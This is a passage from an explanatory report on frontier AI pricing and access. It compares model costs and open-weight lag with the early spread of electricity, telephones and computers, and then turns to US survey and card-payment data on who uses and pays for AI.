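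The total cost of running a fixed set of tests reflects these differences. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at Italy's central bank, lists what it cost to run several models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, programming and knowledge. The prices date from summer 2026, before most of the cuts.

| Model | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the full set of tests | Output tokens per second |
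|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

Opus 4.8 had a lower output price than GPT-5.6 Sol but cost more to test. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had half Sol's output price, but testing it cost only 29 percent less because it generated about 130 million output tokens, twice the median for the models tested.

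### Why Kimi K3 was not cheap

Until 2026 the best-known Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's R1, were cheap. But Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 at $3 for input and $15 for output, about half what OpenAI charged for Sol and about three times the price of GLM-5.2, a somewhat weaker Chinese open-weight model.

One reason is that K3 was good enough to sell at such a price. Taboga reports that it ranked third on the index at release, level with Opus 4.8 and behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 is also expensive to run because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as R1. A third reason is that Moonshot had too few computers to meet demand. Within days it stopped taking new subscriptions, so it had no reason to charge less.

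At first Moonshot had little competition from other sellers of K3, because it announced the model before publishing the parameters. But by the end of September OpenAI was selling GPT-6.1 Sol for $2 and $10, a third less than K3's launch price. Open weights therefore do not guarantee the lowest price near the frontier. Tabarrok thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks because the leading developers also keep finding cheaper ways to deliver a given level of performance.

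### How far open-weight models trail, and what they need

Epoch AI estimates that the lag averaged four months in early 2026, or about 8 points on its capability index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by model. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, still below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November, although the margins of error overlap. These figures predate K3, which probably narrowed the gap for a time. In October, Taboga saw no sign that closed models were pulling away.

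Few people can run the best open-weight models themselves. Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes of memory. Mixture of experts reduces the computation but not the memory, because the model may need any of its parameters for the next token. A good consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes can hold at most 64 billion parameters at this compression, about 2 percent of K3.

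K3 would instead need at least eight data-center processors with 192 gigabytes of memory each. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour each, they would cost $576 a day, whether or not anyone used the model. The same money would pay for about 69 agent tasks a day on Fable 5.2 or 221 on GPT-6.1 Sol. A bank with thousands of employees might use that much, and it might accept a higher cost to keep its data in-house. Individuals and small charities would do better to buy access to the model from a company that serves many customers.

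In 2025 Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. People who own such a card can run these models at home without paying per token, and no supplier can cut them off.

Even with enough hardware, a buyer has only part of what a commercial service provides. Taboga lists the rest: software that runs the model through a task, tools and search, reliable computers, and a company that accepts legal responsibility. Hospitals and banks often need a company that accepts that responsibility. Other buyers find the savings large enough to switch anyway. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

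### Who can afford to wait

How long a buyer waits for a capability depends on their budget as well as on the lag of open-weight models. If the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of *k* each year, a buyer who can spend *B* on a task that now costs *P* has to wait

ln(*P*/*B*)/ln(*k*) years.

If prices fall 13-fold a year (*k* = 13), a buyer who can afford half the current price waits about three months, and one who can afford a tenth waits 11 months. If they fall only fivefold a year, the waits are five and 17 months. The calculation assumes that real work gets cheaper as fast as benchmark questions do, so the waits could be longer.

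By the time a model's price falls to a tenth, a newer model will be out, so a buyer who can pay only a tenth of the original price stays about 11 months behind. Watkins cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the length of task models can complete on their own has doubled about every four months since 2023. If that pace continues, a model four months behind the best one can complete tasks half as long, and a model 11 months behind can complete tasks about 15 percent as long.

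For many users this makes no difference, because cheap models already translate letters, summarize reports and sort customer messages well enough. Watkins advises companies to buy these capabilities on contracts of 12 months or less, so that they benefit when prices fall.

When only the newest model can do a job, users have to weigh the savings from waiting for prices to fall against what they lose in the meantime. Epoch AI imagines an AI that can build the web interface for a complex economic model for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job will cost $5,000 a year later. A firm that would gain $10,000 a month from the interface should pay now, since waiting a year would save it $45,000 but lose it $120,000. A charity that would gain $1,000 a month should wait. The firm gets the capability a year earlier because it has more money to gain.

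Waiting for prices to fall does the most harm to users who face an opponent with a better model, such as a security team under attack or a tenant with a hearing next week. A small software company may also lose customers to a competitor before it can afford the same tools.

The balance would change if open-weight models fell further behind the frontier. In August 2026 Watkins described two possible futures, one in which these models stay within 12 months of the frontier and one in which the gap lasts 18 months or more. Leading developers cutting prices under competitive pressure would be a sign of the first, and they did so within weeks. In the second, access to the best models would become a strategic resource like capital. Watkins advises mid-sized organizations to prepare by forming groups that buy AI together while they still have bargaining power.

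## What happened when earlier technologies were sold to businesses first

Electricity, the telephone and the computer were all sold mostly to businesses at first, and all three ended up in most American homes. Supporters of selling AI to businesses first can point to this history, as Thompson did when he compared today's models to mainframe computers. People who can't afford the newest models may likewise hope that cheaper versions will reach them in time. But the history supports the argument only if the early customers' payments caused the later spread. If rival firms, a court order or public loans did more, people without access have less reason to wait for the leading sellers to serve them.

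### Electricity in factories and city homes

Thomas Edison's company began selling electricity from a station on Pearl Street in New York in September 1882. After a month it had 59 customers with about 400 lamps among them, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Edison chose the financial district because many potential customers and investors were nearby. Early electricity cost about $3 per kilowatt-hour in today's money, roughly 25 times what American households now pay, according to the IAEE, an association of energy economists. By 1909 the price had fallen to about $0.38. The IAEE attributes the drop to better technology and to competition, since cities often let several companies serve the same area.

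Edison's lighting customers wanted power in the evening, which left his company's generators idle for most of the day. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the company promoted electric motors to fill those hours, because serving daytime customers added little to its costs. Clothing makers, textile mills and printers were among the first to switch, since they needed clean, steady power. Electricity was cheaper than steam mainly for small users, because small steam engines wasted fuel. Large factories could usually run their own steam engines for less, so they had less reason to buy electricity than print shops did.

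Samuel Insull came to Chicago in 1892 to run its Edison company and looked for ways to sell more electricity when demand was low. He sold power to streetcars and amusement parks and promoted appliances such as electric irons. His customers paid a fixed charge for the capacity they might need at the busiest time, plus a charge for each unit they used, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that favors free markets. Insull undercut his competitors, and within ten years he had a virtual monopoly of central-station electricity in the city, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago.

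A business customer could make electricity cheaper for a household. Suppose a kilowatt of generating capacity costs $100 a year and fuel costs 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses the whole kilowatt for four hours every evening uses 1,460 kilowatt-hours a year, and would have to pay 7.8 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover both costs. Suppose a workshop then uses the same kilowatt for eight hours every day, while the household doesn't need it, and pays 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The workshop covers its own fuel and $58 of the $100, so the household's price can fall to 3.8 cents. Both customers gain because they need the same equipment at different times.

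This is the best historical support for selling to businesses first, but it applies only partly to AI. OpenAI's 40 percent discount for customers who can wait up to eight hours also uses idle equipment. But an AI developer can use idle chips to train its next model, while Insull had no other use for a generator at noon. Business and personal use of AI also overlap during the day, so an extra business customer may add to the shortage of chips.

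Insull also wanted regulation, and in 1898 he proposed that states give each utility an exclusive territory and in return set its prices according to its costs. By 1917, the IAEE reports, 45 states had adopted statewide regulation. Hausman and Neufeld (1989) list the potential for abusive pricing among the reasons people demanded it. David and Wright (1999) point out in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that state regulation also largely freed utilities from town governments and made it easier to finance networks covering whole regions. Larger power stations and wider networks lowered the cost of electricity, and the rates customers paid fell substantially after 1914–17. Because regulation helped make production cheaper, it is hard to separate the effects of the two on rates.

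Businesses that bought electricity early did not necessarily gain much from it at first. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used electricity to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. According to David's figures, quoted in Pethokoukis's *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023), electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light. Neither share passed 50 percent until about the 1920s.

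The delay in factories came largely from their design. A steam engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to the machines. Factories at first replaced the engine with electric motors and kept the shafts and belts. Most of the gain came later, when they gave each machine its own motor. Machines could then stand in the order of the work instead of in rows along a shaft, buildings could be lighter and have a single story, and a repair in one department no longer stopped the others. But it rarely paid to tear down a working factory to get these benefits.

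David and Wright calculate that electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Over that decade, manufacturing output grew more than 5 percent a year faster than the labor and capital that went into it, compared with less than 1 percent a year over the previous three decades. They credit electricity along with two other causes: wages had risen sharply after mass immigration from Europe ended, which pushed firms to reorganize, and companies were investing heavily in new plants.

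About half of American homes had electricity by the mid-1920s, perhaps only six years after electricity supplied half of factory horsepower, though the two measures are not strictly comparable. By 1940, 78.7 percent of occupied homes had electric lights. Households got electricity while industry was still electrifying, and many had electric light before a nearby factory had rearranged its machines to suit electric power.

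### Farms and public loans

Farms got electricity later than cities did. In 1930 only about one farm in ten had it, compared with most city homes. The price of generating power had fallen, but a farm also needed a line to deliver it. If a mile of line cost $1,500, each customer's share was $30 when the line served 50 houses and $500 when it served three farms. A farm family might use no more electricity than a family in town, so a private utility had little reason to spend that much more to reach one.

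In May 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent public money at low interest, mostly to cooperatives that farmers set up to build and run their own power lines. Repaying $500 over 25 years takes $3.90 a month at 8 percent interest but $2.39 at 3 percent. In 1940 almost all city residents had electric light, while more than 20 percent of all American homes still used kerosene or gasoline lamps, according to IEEE REACH's *Electric Light Teacher Background* (2018). About a third of farms had electricity by 1940 and more than three quarters by 1950.

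The loans were not the only reason electricity spread to more farms. Farm incomes recovered from the Depression, and private utilities also built rural lines, partly to keep customers from joining cooperatives. But by 1935, after half a century of selling electricity, utilities still served only about one farm in ten. Most of the public money was lent rather than given away, which suggests that many farms could pay for electricity over time if someone financed the line.

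### Telephones before and after Bell's patents expired

The telephone began as a near-monopoly. *Telephomania* (2014), an essay on the early industry, describes how the investors who owned Alexander Graham Bell's patents agreed in 1879 to divide the market with Western Union, the telegraph company. Western Union kept the telegraph and the Bell investors took the telephone. The Bell company sold mainly to businesses and well-off households. In New York in the mid-1890s, a business line could cost up to $240 a year, more than half the average worker's earnings.

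Bell's basic patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and anyone could then make telephones or start a telephone company. Purple Motes' *early U.S. telephone competition* gives figures for the years before and after.

| | January 1894 | January 1908 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones in the United States | 266,000 | 6.1 million |
| Bell's share | 89% | 50% |
| Bell's telephones | about 237,000 | about 3 million |
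| Other companies' telephones | about 29,000 | about 3 million |

The number of telephones grew 23-fold in these 14 years. In the previous 14 years, it had grown only about fivefold, from roughly 50,000. Adjusted for inflation, Bell's revenue per telephone fell by about half. Purple Motes attributes this mainly to Bell's price cuts. Some of the fall probably came from the growing share of households and small-town customers, who paid less than city businesses even before any price cut.

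Defenders of high prices for frontier AI worry that competition would leave developers too little money for the next model. Bell's experience is mildly reassuring. Its revenue per telephone halved, but it had about 13 times as many telephones, so its total revenue grew more than sixfold after inflation. A frontier developer that halved its prices could not count on the same growth, because a telephone network becomes more valuable to each customer as others join. The developer would also have to replace its product every few months, which Bell did not.

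Competition also reached places that Bell had neglected. In 1920 about 39 percent of farms had a telephone, slightly more than the share of all American households, although only a few percent had electricity from a utility. Both services had to cover the same distances between farms, but a telephone line carried very little power, and farmers could build one themselves, sometimes using their fence wire. People left out by the main supplier could therefore build their own service when the equipment was cheap and the law allowed it. Open-weight models give users some of the same freedom, but the best ones need far more expensive hardware than a farm telephone line did.

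Competition also had drawbacks. Bell often refused to connect its customers with those of other companies, so a shop might need two telephones to reach everyone in town. Sterling, Bernt and Weiss date the end of local competition to about 1921, when Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which made it easier for telephone companies to merge. The share of households with a telephone rose only from about 35 percent in 1920 to 41 percent in 1930, and fell during the Depression. By 1940 only a quarter of farms still had one. The end of competition may have slowed the spread of telephones, but farm incomes had also collapsed, and telephones had to compete with electricity and cars for the money families had left.

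### The social calls that companies discouraged

Selling to businesses first can also affect what a supplier thinks its product is for. *America Calling*, by the sociologist Claude Fischer, examines the telephone's use in three California communities. According to the publisher's description, women eagerly used the telephone to keep up with friends and organize church and family life, and the industry vigorously discouraged this before eventually promoting it.

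In an article on telephone advertising, Fischer (1990) argues that the telephone's promoters saw it as the telegraph's descendant and mistakenly assumed that people would use it the same way, for short and practical messages. Advertisements recommended it for ordering groceries and sending urgent news, and companies complained about frivolous calls, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series. *Why Social Media Is Like The Telephone Circa 1915* (Rourke, 2009) quotes a professor who also complained, saying that the telephone let neighbors repeatedly interrupt his leisure.

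Cost may also have been a reason. Many customers paid a flat monthly fee, so a long chat brought in no extra money but tied up a line that others might be sharing. AI subscriptions create the same conflict, which developers manage with usage caps. A telephone company that sold only expensive business lines would have had even less reason to learn what households wanted.

Telephone companies began to promote social calls in the 1920s. Households had by then been making such calls for decades, even though the companies' advertisements had encouraged other uses. Social calls gave people with no business to conduct a reason to pay for a line, though they do not by themselves explain why more households could afford one. Early business customers had paid for much of the network, but the way they used it was a poor guide to what would later sell.

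### From leased mainframes to the spreadsheet

Only large organizations could afford the first commercial computers, and most leased them. In 1959, rent for the IBM 1401, a popular business computer, started at about $2,500 a month. IBM also dominated the older punched-card machine business, and in 1952 the US government sued it for monopolizing that market.

IBM settled in January 1956 through a consent decree, without admitting wrongdoing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956) required IBM to offer its machines for sale on terms roughly as good for the customer as a lease. IBM had previously only rented some of this equipment, according to Tech Monitor. The company also had to license its patents to anyone who asked, usually for a reasonable royalty, and to sell spare parts to owners and independent repair firms. These terms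 let other companies buy, repair and resell IBM computers, which gave smaller customers a second-hand market.

Two other terms have close parallels in AI. IBM could not require customers to disclose what they would use a standard machine for, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI ask customers how they will use restricted abilities before approving them. IBM also ran service bureaus, which processed other companies' data for a fee, much as AI developers now run models for their customers. It had to move this business into a separate company, charge prices that covered its costs and supply competing bureaus with machines on the same terms. The government later explained that this was meant to stop IBM from subsidizing its own bureaus at the expense of independent ones. Ramzanali and Wheeler want somewhat similar duties for AI developers.

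From 1965, Digital Equipment Corporation sold the PDP-8, an early minicomputer, for about $18,000, a price that a laboratory or a department could afford. Other customers used time-sharing, in which many people used one large computer at once through terminals and paid for their use. IBM offered two such services in 1968, one for programming and one for word processing, and the government made it transfer both to the separate company.

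Time-sharing is the closest of these products to a frontier model behind an API. In both cases, customers rent part of a distant machine, pay for what they use and depend on the owner for access. Cheap microprocessors, which put a computer's central circuits on one chip, eventually made owning a computer a better deal than renting for many time-sharing customers. Small open-weight models that run on a home graphics card could similarly make running their own model a better deal for some AI users, though not for those who need a frontier model.

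The personal computer started with hobbyists, rather than with mainframe makers gradually expanding to customers with smaller budgets. The Altair 8800, which reached hobbyists in 1975, was a kit that cost about $400 and had no screen or keyboard. Apple began selling the Apple II in 1977 for $1,298. Adjusted for inflation, a month's rent for the cheapest IBM 1401 would have bought about four Apple IIs.

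Hobbyists bought personal computers before businesses did. In 1979 Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, for about $100. If a manager changed one number in a budget, the program recalculated the rest, a job that could take hours by hand. Many people bought an Apple II just to run it. IBM entered the market in 1981 with a machine built largely from other companies' parts, and competitors soon sold compatible computers for less.

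Small firms selling to hobbyists first showed that a home computer could exist. Business demand then helped bring prices down for homes, because chips and software cost less per copy as sales grew. About 8 percent of American households had a computer in 1984, 37 percent in 1997 and 51 percent in 2000. Public money also helped at the start, because the US military and the space program were the main early customers for integrated circuits, the chips from which microprocessors later developed.

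The effect of the consent decree is harder to judge. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum in Support of Partial Termination* (1995), IBM no longer dominated personal computers by 1995, and customers could easily switch to another maker. But the government was still investigating whether IBM had market power over its mainframes and one family of mid-sized computers. After 39 years under the decree, IBM's position had weakened most in markets for new kinds of machines. Patent licenses may have helped some of the new firms, but cheap chips probably mattered more.

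### Shorter delays but larger gaps in use between countries

The American cases provide little evidence about countries that received these technologies later. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. It separates two things that adoption figures often combine: the delay before a technology arrives in a country and how intensively the country uses it afterward.

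Comin and Mestieri found that when a technology's use is plotted over time, the curves for different countries have much the same shape. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later in that country, and one that is still lower after many years means the country uses it less. The table gives their average results for eight of the 25 technologies.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average delay, in years | Intensity of use (Western average = 100) |
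|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanized spinning | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 73 | 63 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

The averages include Western countries, so they understate the gap between the West and the rest of the world. Comin and Mestieri also fitted separate trends for the two groups. For a technology invented in 1820, these trends imply a delay of about 37 years in Western countries and 79 years elsewhere, a difference of 42 years. For one invented in 1983, the delays are about 11 and 14 years, a difference of three or four years. But the gap in intensity widened, with intensity outside the West falling from about 55 percent of the Western level for a technology from 1820 to 24 percent for one from 1983.

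Comin and Mestieri adjust their intensity figures for income, because poorer countries buy less of everything. The figures therefore measure a shortfall beyond what low income would predict, rather than simply the number of telephones or computers per person. In their model, an intensity 1 percent lower means about 4.6 percent less output from the technology, so the gaps in actual use are much wider than the gaps in the table.

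The evidence for a steadily growing gap is weaker than the evidence for shorter delays. In the table, the telephone and the car have larger gaps than the personal computer and the internet. Comin and Mestieri acknowledge that intensity may instead have dropped once, for technologies invented after about 1860, though a steady decline fits their data better. They also had to exclude 35 percent of their country-and-technology pairs, which gave implausible or imprecise delays. The set of countries also differs by technology, with 23 for spinning and 75 for electricity.

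The distinction between how late a technology arrives and how intensively it is used still matters for AI, because a chatbot can reach nearly every country within days of its release while leaving large differences in how much people use it and which model they get. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in delay and intensity widen the income gap between Western and other countries 2.9-fold between 1820 and 2000, compared with an actual increase of 3.9-fold. They found that delays mattered a great deal in the 19th century, while intensity accounts for the divergence in the 20th. They do not try to explain why some countries used technologies less, so their study cannot show whether selling to businesses first contributed.

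### What widened access in each case

The table compares the likely contribution of early business customers with that of other causes.

| Group that gained access | Main cause | Other causes | What early business customers contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| City homes with electricity, 1900–1930 | Cheaper production from large power stations | Competition at first, then state regulation | Paid for capacity that homes used at other hours |
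| Farms with electricity, 1935–1950 | Public loans | Rising farm incomes, rival private lines | Very little directly |
| New telephone customers, 1894–1908 | Competition | Cheaper equipment | Paid for Bell's early network |
| Homes with computers, 1977–2000 | Cheaper chips | Competition, early military purchases, possibly the IBM decree | Bought enough machines and software to lower prices |

These judgments are rough because the causes overlap. Competition among telephone companies depended on law, since it began when the patents expired. Insull's monopoly lowered costs by serving a whole city, which suggests that a single supplier can widen access if its costs fall with scale and outside pressure stops it from keeping all the savings. For Insull, that pressure came at first from competitors, from factories that could generate their own power, and later from regulators.

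Business customers did most to help spread a technology to households where the two groups shared equipment or bought the same mass-produced goods. They helped least on farms, where the obstacle was the cost of reaching each customer. The farm loans are therefore a more useful precedent than Insull's pricing for people who would cost a frontier developer more than they pay.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

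Unlike technologies that were sold to businesses first, ChatGPT was free to the public when OpenAI released it in November 2022, at a time when the company had little business revenue. It passed a billion weekly users in under four years, while electricity took about 40 years to reach half of the homes in one country. Basic chatbots have therefore not stayed with businesses for decades, as early computers did.

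The internet, which made this speed possible, did not start with business customers either. Its developers meant it for the military and scholars, and few imagined that businesses might use it, according to an essay in LIRNEasia's *ICTs and loneliness* (2012). Public money paid for much of the early work. A history of AI that begins with today's corporate contracts would leave out earlier public investment.

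Most people can also use AI with the phone and internet connection they already have, whereas a farmer in 1930 could not benefit from cheaper electricity until someone built a line. But once a farm had paid for its line, it could run a lamp for very little, while a frontier agent is expensive every time it runs. The obstacle is now the cost of use rather than connection. A farm cooperative could eventually pay off its line, but an allowance for tokens would have to continue for as long as people needed it.

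A more important difference is that free users of AI get a weaker model than paying companies do, whereas a farmhouse on the grid got the same electricity as a factory, and a household with a telephone could call the same people as a bank. Counting free users like homes with electricity would exaggerate how widely frontier AI has spread. Computers are a better comparison on this point, because a desktop machine in 1985 was also much weaker than a mainframe but was still good enough for a household budget.

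David's explanation for slow gains may carry over to AI better than the adoption dates. Companies will probably have to reorganize their work to benefit fully from AI, as factories did for electric motors. However, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an anonymous summary of David's paper, lists differences David saw between electricity and computers. One is that a company's data and routines do not wear out as a factory building does, so wear never forces the company to replace them. If AI agents can do some of the reorganizing, the delay could be much shorter than it was for electricity, but few companies have tested this.

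These three technologies are famous because they spread. Other products sold to businesses first never reached most homes. The Bloomberg terminal, a financial data service from the early 1980s, still costs tens of thousands of dollars a year, and its customers are mostly financial firms. Its price has stayed high because these firms keep paying for information that is worth more to them if they get it before others do. Ordinary chatbots have not followed this pattern, but a frontier model that gives its users an edge in trading, litigation or software could.

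## Who uses frontier AI now, and how much price explains

Free chatbots are available in most countries, so the number of people who use AI is a poor guide to who uses a frontier model. It helps to distinguish three kinds of use: any use, including on free plans; paid use; and intensive use of the strongest models. The price of a plan can explain why people do not pay, but it cannot directly explain why someone has never used AI, because a free plan costs nothing beyond a device and a connection. Price probably matters most for intensive use, which is also the hardest to measure.

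### Many users, few heavy users

In November 2025, half of American adults under 65 used generative AI outside work, up from 36 percent in August 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that by May 2026, 45.2 percent of employed adults used it for work, but only 6.3 percent of all work hours were spent using it. If users work as many hours as everyone else, they spend about 14 percent of their working time with it, or 5.6 hours of a 40-hour week.

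Workers vary widely around that average. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Nine percent of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority. This pattern is consistent with unequal access to good models but does not establish it, because people are not very good at judging how much time a tool saves them, and managers and professionals may have more work that AI can do.

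The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI. The table shows their answers beside the other American figures, including one on payment, taken from card records.

| Group | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adults under 65 who use generative AI outside work | 50% | November 2025 |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | August 2026 |
| Employees who use it at least a few times a week | 32% | August 2026 |
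| Employees who use it daily | 16% | August 2026 |
| Workers who say it saves them eight or more hours a week | 9% | Summer 2026 |
| Consumers who pay for it on their own card | 2.9% | April 2026 |

Even daily users may not need a frontier model, because cheap models already handle much of their searching and writing well. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they now spend less time on those two tasks.

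### Who pays

The best evidence on payment comes from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which uses anonymized credit and debit card records from the payments company Fiserv. The records cover 174 million American consumers and 114 billion transactions between January 2021 and April 2026. The researchers identified payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI from the transaction descriptions, and also knew each consumer's age, income and region.

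A person who pays for ChatGPT with a card from another bank would look like a non-payer in these records. To reduce this problem, the researchers kept only the months in which a consumer made at least 20 transactions, which left 82 million people (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). This filter probably removes many people who are poor or mostly use cash. One of the four researchers is a paid consultant to Fiserv, though he states that the company did not direct the study.

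In April 2026, 2.9 percent of consumers paid for at least one of the four companies' products: 2.4 percent paid for OpenAI's and 0.5 percent for Anthropic's. Nearly all paying consumers had basic plans that cost $30 a month or less. The share who paid was 1.7 times as high among people with incomes above $200,000 as among those with incomes below $50,000. It was 1.8 times as high among people under 55 as among older people.

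The study leaves out free plans and business accounts, so 2.9 percent is far below the share of Americans who use AI. It may also undercount subscribers, since Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, notes that the records may miss subscriptions bought through Apple's and Google's app stores. This could matter, because 2.4 percent of roughly 265 million American adults is 6.4 million subscribers, only 13 percent of OpenAI's roughly 50 million worldwide, which seems low for such a large and rich market. Still, data from the bank PNC, reported by CBS News, show that about 2 percent of US households pay, most of them $20 a month.

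Few consumers therefore buy much use of a frontier model on their own cards. The $20 plans of late 2026 include little or no use of the top models. The card records end before these models appeared, but the share of consumers on plans of $100 or more was so small that it would have to grow many times over to reach 1 percent.

A small group can still account for much of the spending. If 95 of 100 subscribers pay $20 a month and five pay $200, the five supply about a third of the revenue. The New Consumer (2026) reports that Claude has far fewer paying users in the United States than ChatGPT, but that each spends much more on average, and that this gap is growing.

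Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens*, based on another set of card records, reports that the share of cardholders who pay for AI roughly doubled in a year. The gap between income groups can widen even if the share who pay doubles in each group. If 1 percent of poorer people and 2 percent of richer people paid at first, and both shares doubled, the gap would grow from one percentage point to two, although richer people would still be twice as likely to pay.

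### Why most rich people do not pay either

A $20-a-month plan costs $240 a year, which is about 0.5 percent of a $50,000 income and 0.12 percent of a $200,000 one. The plan takes four times as large a share of the lower income, but the difference in how many people pay at each income level is much smaller.

The share of high earners who pay must also be low. The lowest-income group presumably pays no more often than the average consumer, so its share is at most 2.9 percent. The share among people earning over $200,000 is then at most 1.7 times that, or 4.9 percent. More than 95 percent of people who could easily afford a subscription do not buy one on their own card. Some have an account through work, but most of the others must think the paid version is not worth $20 a month when a free one exists.

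The Stanford working paper *What is Generative AI Worth?* supports this explanation. The researchers asked representative samples of American adults how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the median was $11.40, up from $3.40 the previous July, and the mean was $124.50. People usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and free users deciding whether to subscribe would be paying only for what the paid plan adds. So a $20 subscription is probably a poor deal for well over half of users, whatever their income.

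The mean is 11 times the median because some people value AI very highly. Price could harm these people most. Someone may refuse $100 to give up a chatbot and still be unable to afford $20 for a better one, and in the card records that person looks the same as someone who has no use for the better one.

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told New England Public Media (2026) that the number of subscribers could quadruple but that they would always be a minority of users. Quadrupling from the current 50 million would bring subscribers to 200 million, less than a fifth of the people who now use ChatGPT every week. Turley also said that OpenAI first introduced subscriptions to keep the site usable when demand exceeded its computing power, not to make money.

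Income matters even where use is free. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used browsing records from American homes between 2021 and 2024, which include visits to ChatGPT whether or not the user paid. They found gaps in use by income and age that grew over time. Subscription prices can hardly have caused these gaps directly. Richer people are more likely to have office jobs where they learn to use such tools, and to know others who use them.

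### Price sensitivity and switching

Subscribers leave readily. Faisal gives the share of first-time customers in the study by Egan and colleagues who were still paying after each interval.

| Time since first payment | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | about 65% |
| 3 months | 65% | about 50% |
| 6 months | 55% | about 40% |
| 12 months | about 45% | about 30% |

Across the four companies, between 20 and 45 percent of customers stayed for a year, compared with about 70 percent for Netflix and Spotify in the same records. In *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, Lisa (2026) reports 91 percent for business software, but that figure measures revenue kept rather than customers and comes from a different survey.

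Most subscribers who leave do so early. OpenAI loses 23 percent of new subscribers in the first month but only about 3 percent a month between the sixth and the twelfth, so many people seem to buy a month to try it. PNC gives a more favorable account of its own records, saying that subscriptions are "getting stickier" and last seven months on average. The two findings may be similar, because at the rates in the OpenAI column above, a new subscriber pays for about seven of the first 12 months on average.

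A customer who leaves one company may still be using good models from another. Egan and colleagues found that switching rises around major releases, when a rival may have the better product. Many consumers also paid for more than one service, though this became less common as the services' features overlapped more.

The researchers built a statistical model of demand to estimate how interchangeable consumers find the services. Someone might pay for both ChatGPT and Claude because each makes the other more useful, or because they value AI highly in general. Following the same people over time helps distinguish these explanations. Consumers differed greatly in how much they value AI in general and much less in which company they prefer. They also increasingly treated the services as substitutes, meaning that having one made a second less valuable.

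According to Faisal, the model implies that a 10 percent price rise would cut demand by 46 percent. A company with 1 million subscribers at $20 a month would keep 540,000 of them at $22, and its monthly revenue would fall from $20 million to $11.9 million. Under the pricing rule used earlier for API sellers, an elasticity of 4.6 supports a margin of about 22 percent, far below the 90 percent implied by the estimate for sellers of the same open-weight model. Egan and colleagues conclude that consumers will probably keep a large share of the benefit unless one company's quality becomes much better than its rivals'.

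But the 46 percent is a poor guide to how many people a high price excludes. Estimates of this kind usually describe one company raising its price while its rivals do not, so many of the lost customers would switch to a rival or a free plan. If every company charged 10 percent more, fewer would leave. The estimate also relies on the model's assumptions, because the usual American price of a basic plan has stayed near $20 since 2023 and there are few real price rises to study. It mostly concerns plans at $30 or less, and a programmer who depends on a $200 plan might respond quite differently.

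### Firms

The U.S. Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about their use of AI. In the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, 24.6 percent used it, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In health care, the share rose from 18.1 to 27.6 percent. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable because, as the Federal Reserve (2026) explains, the bureau then asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, while it now asks about AI used in any business function.

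Larger firms use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the latest six surveys.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |

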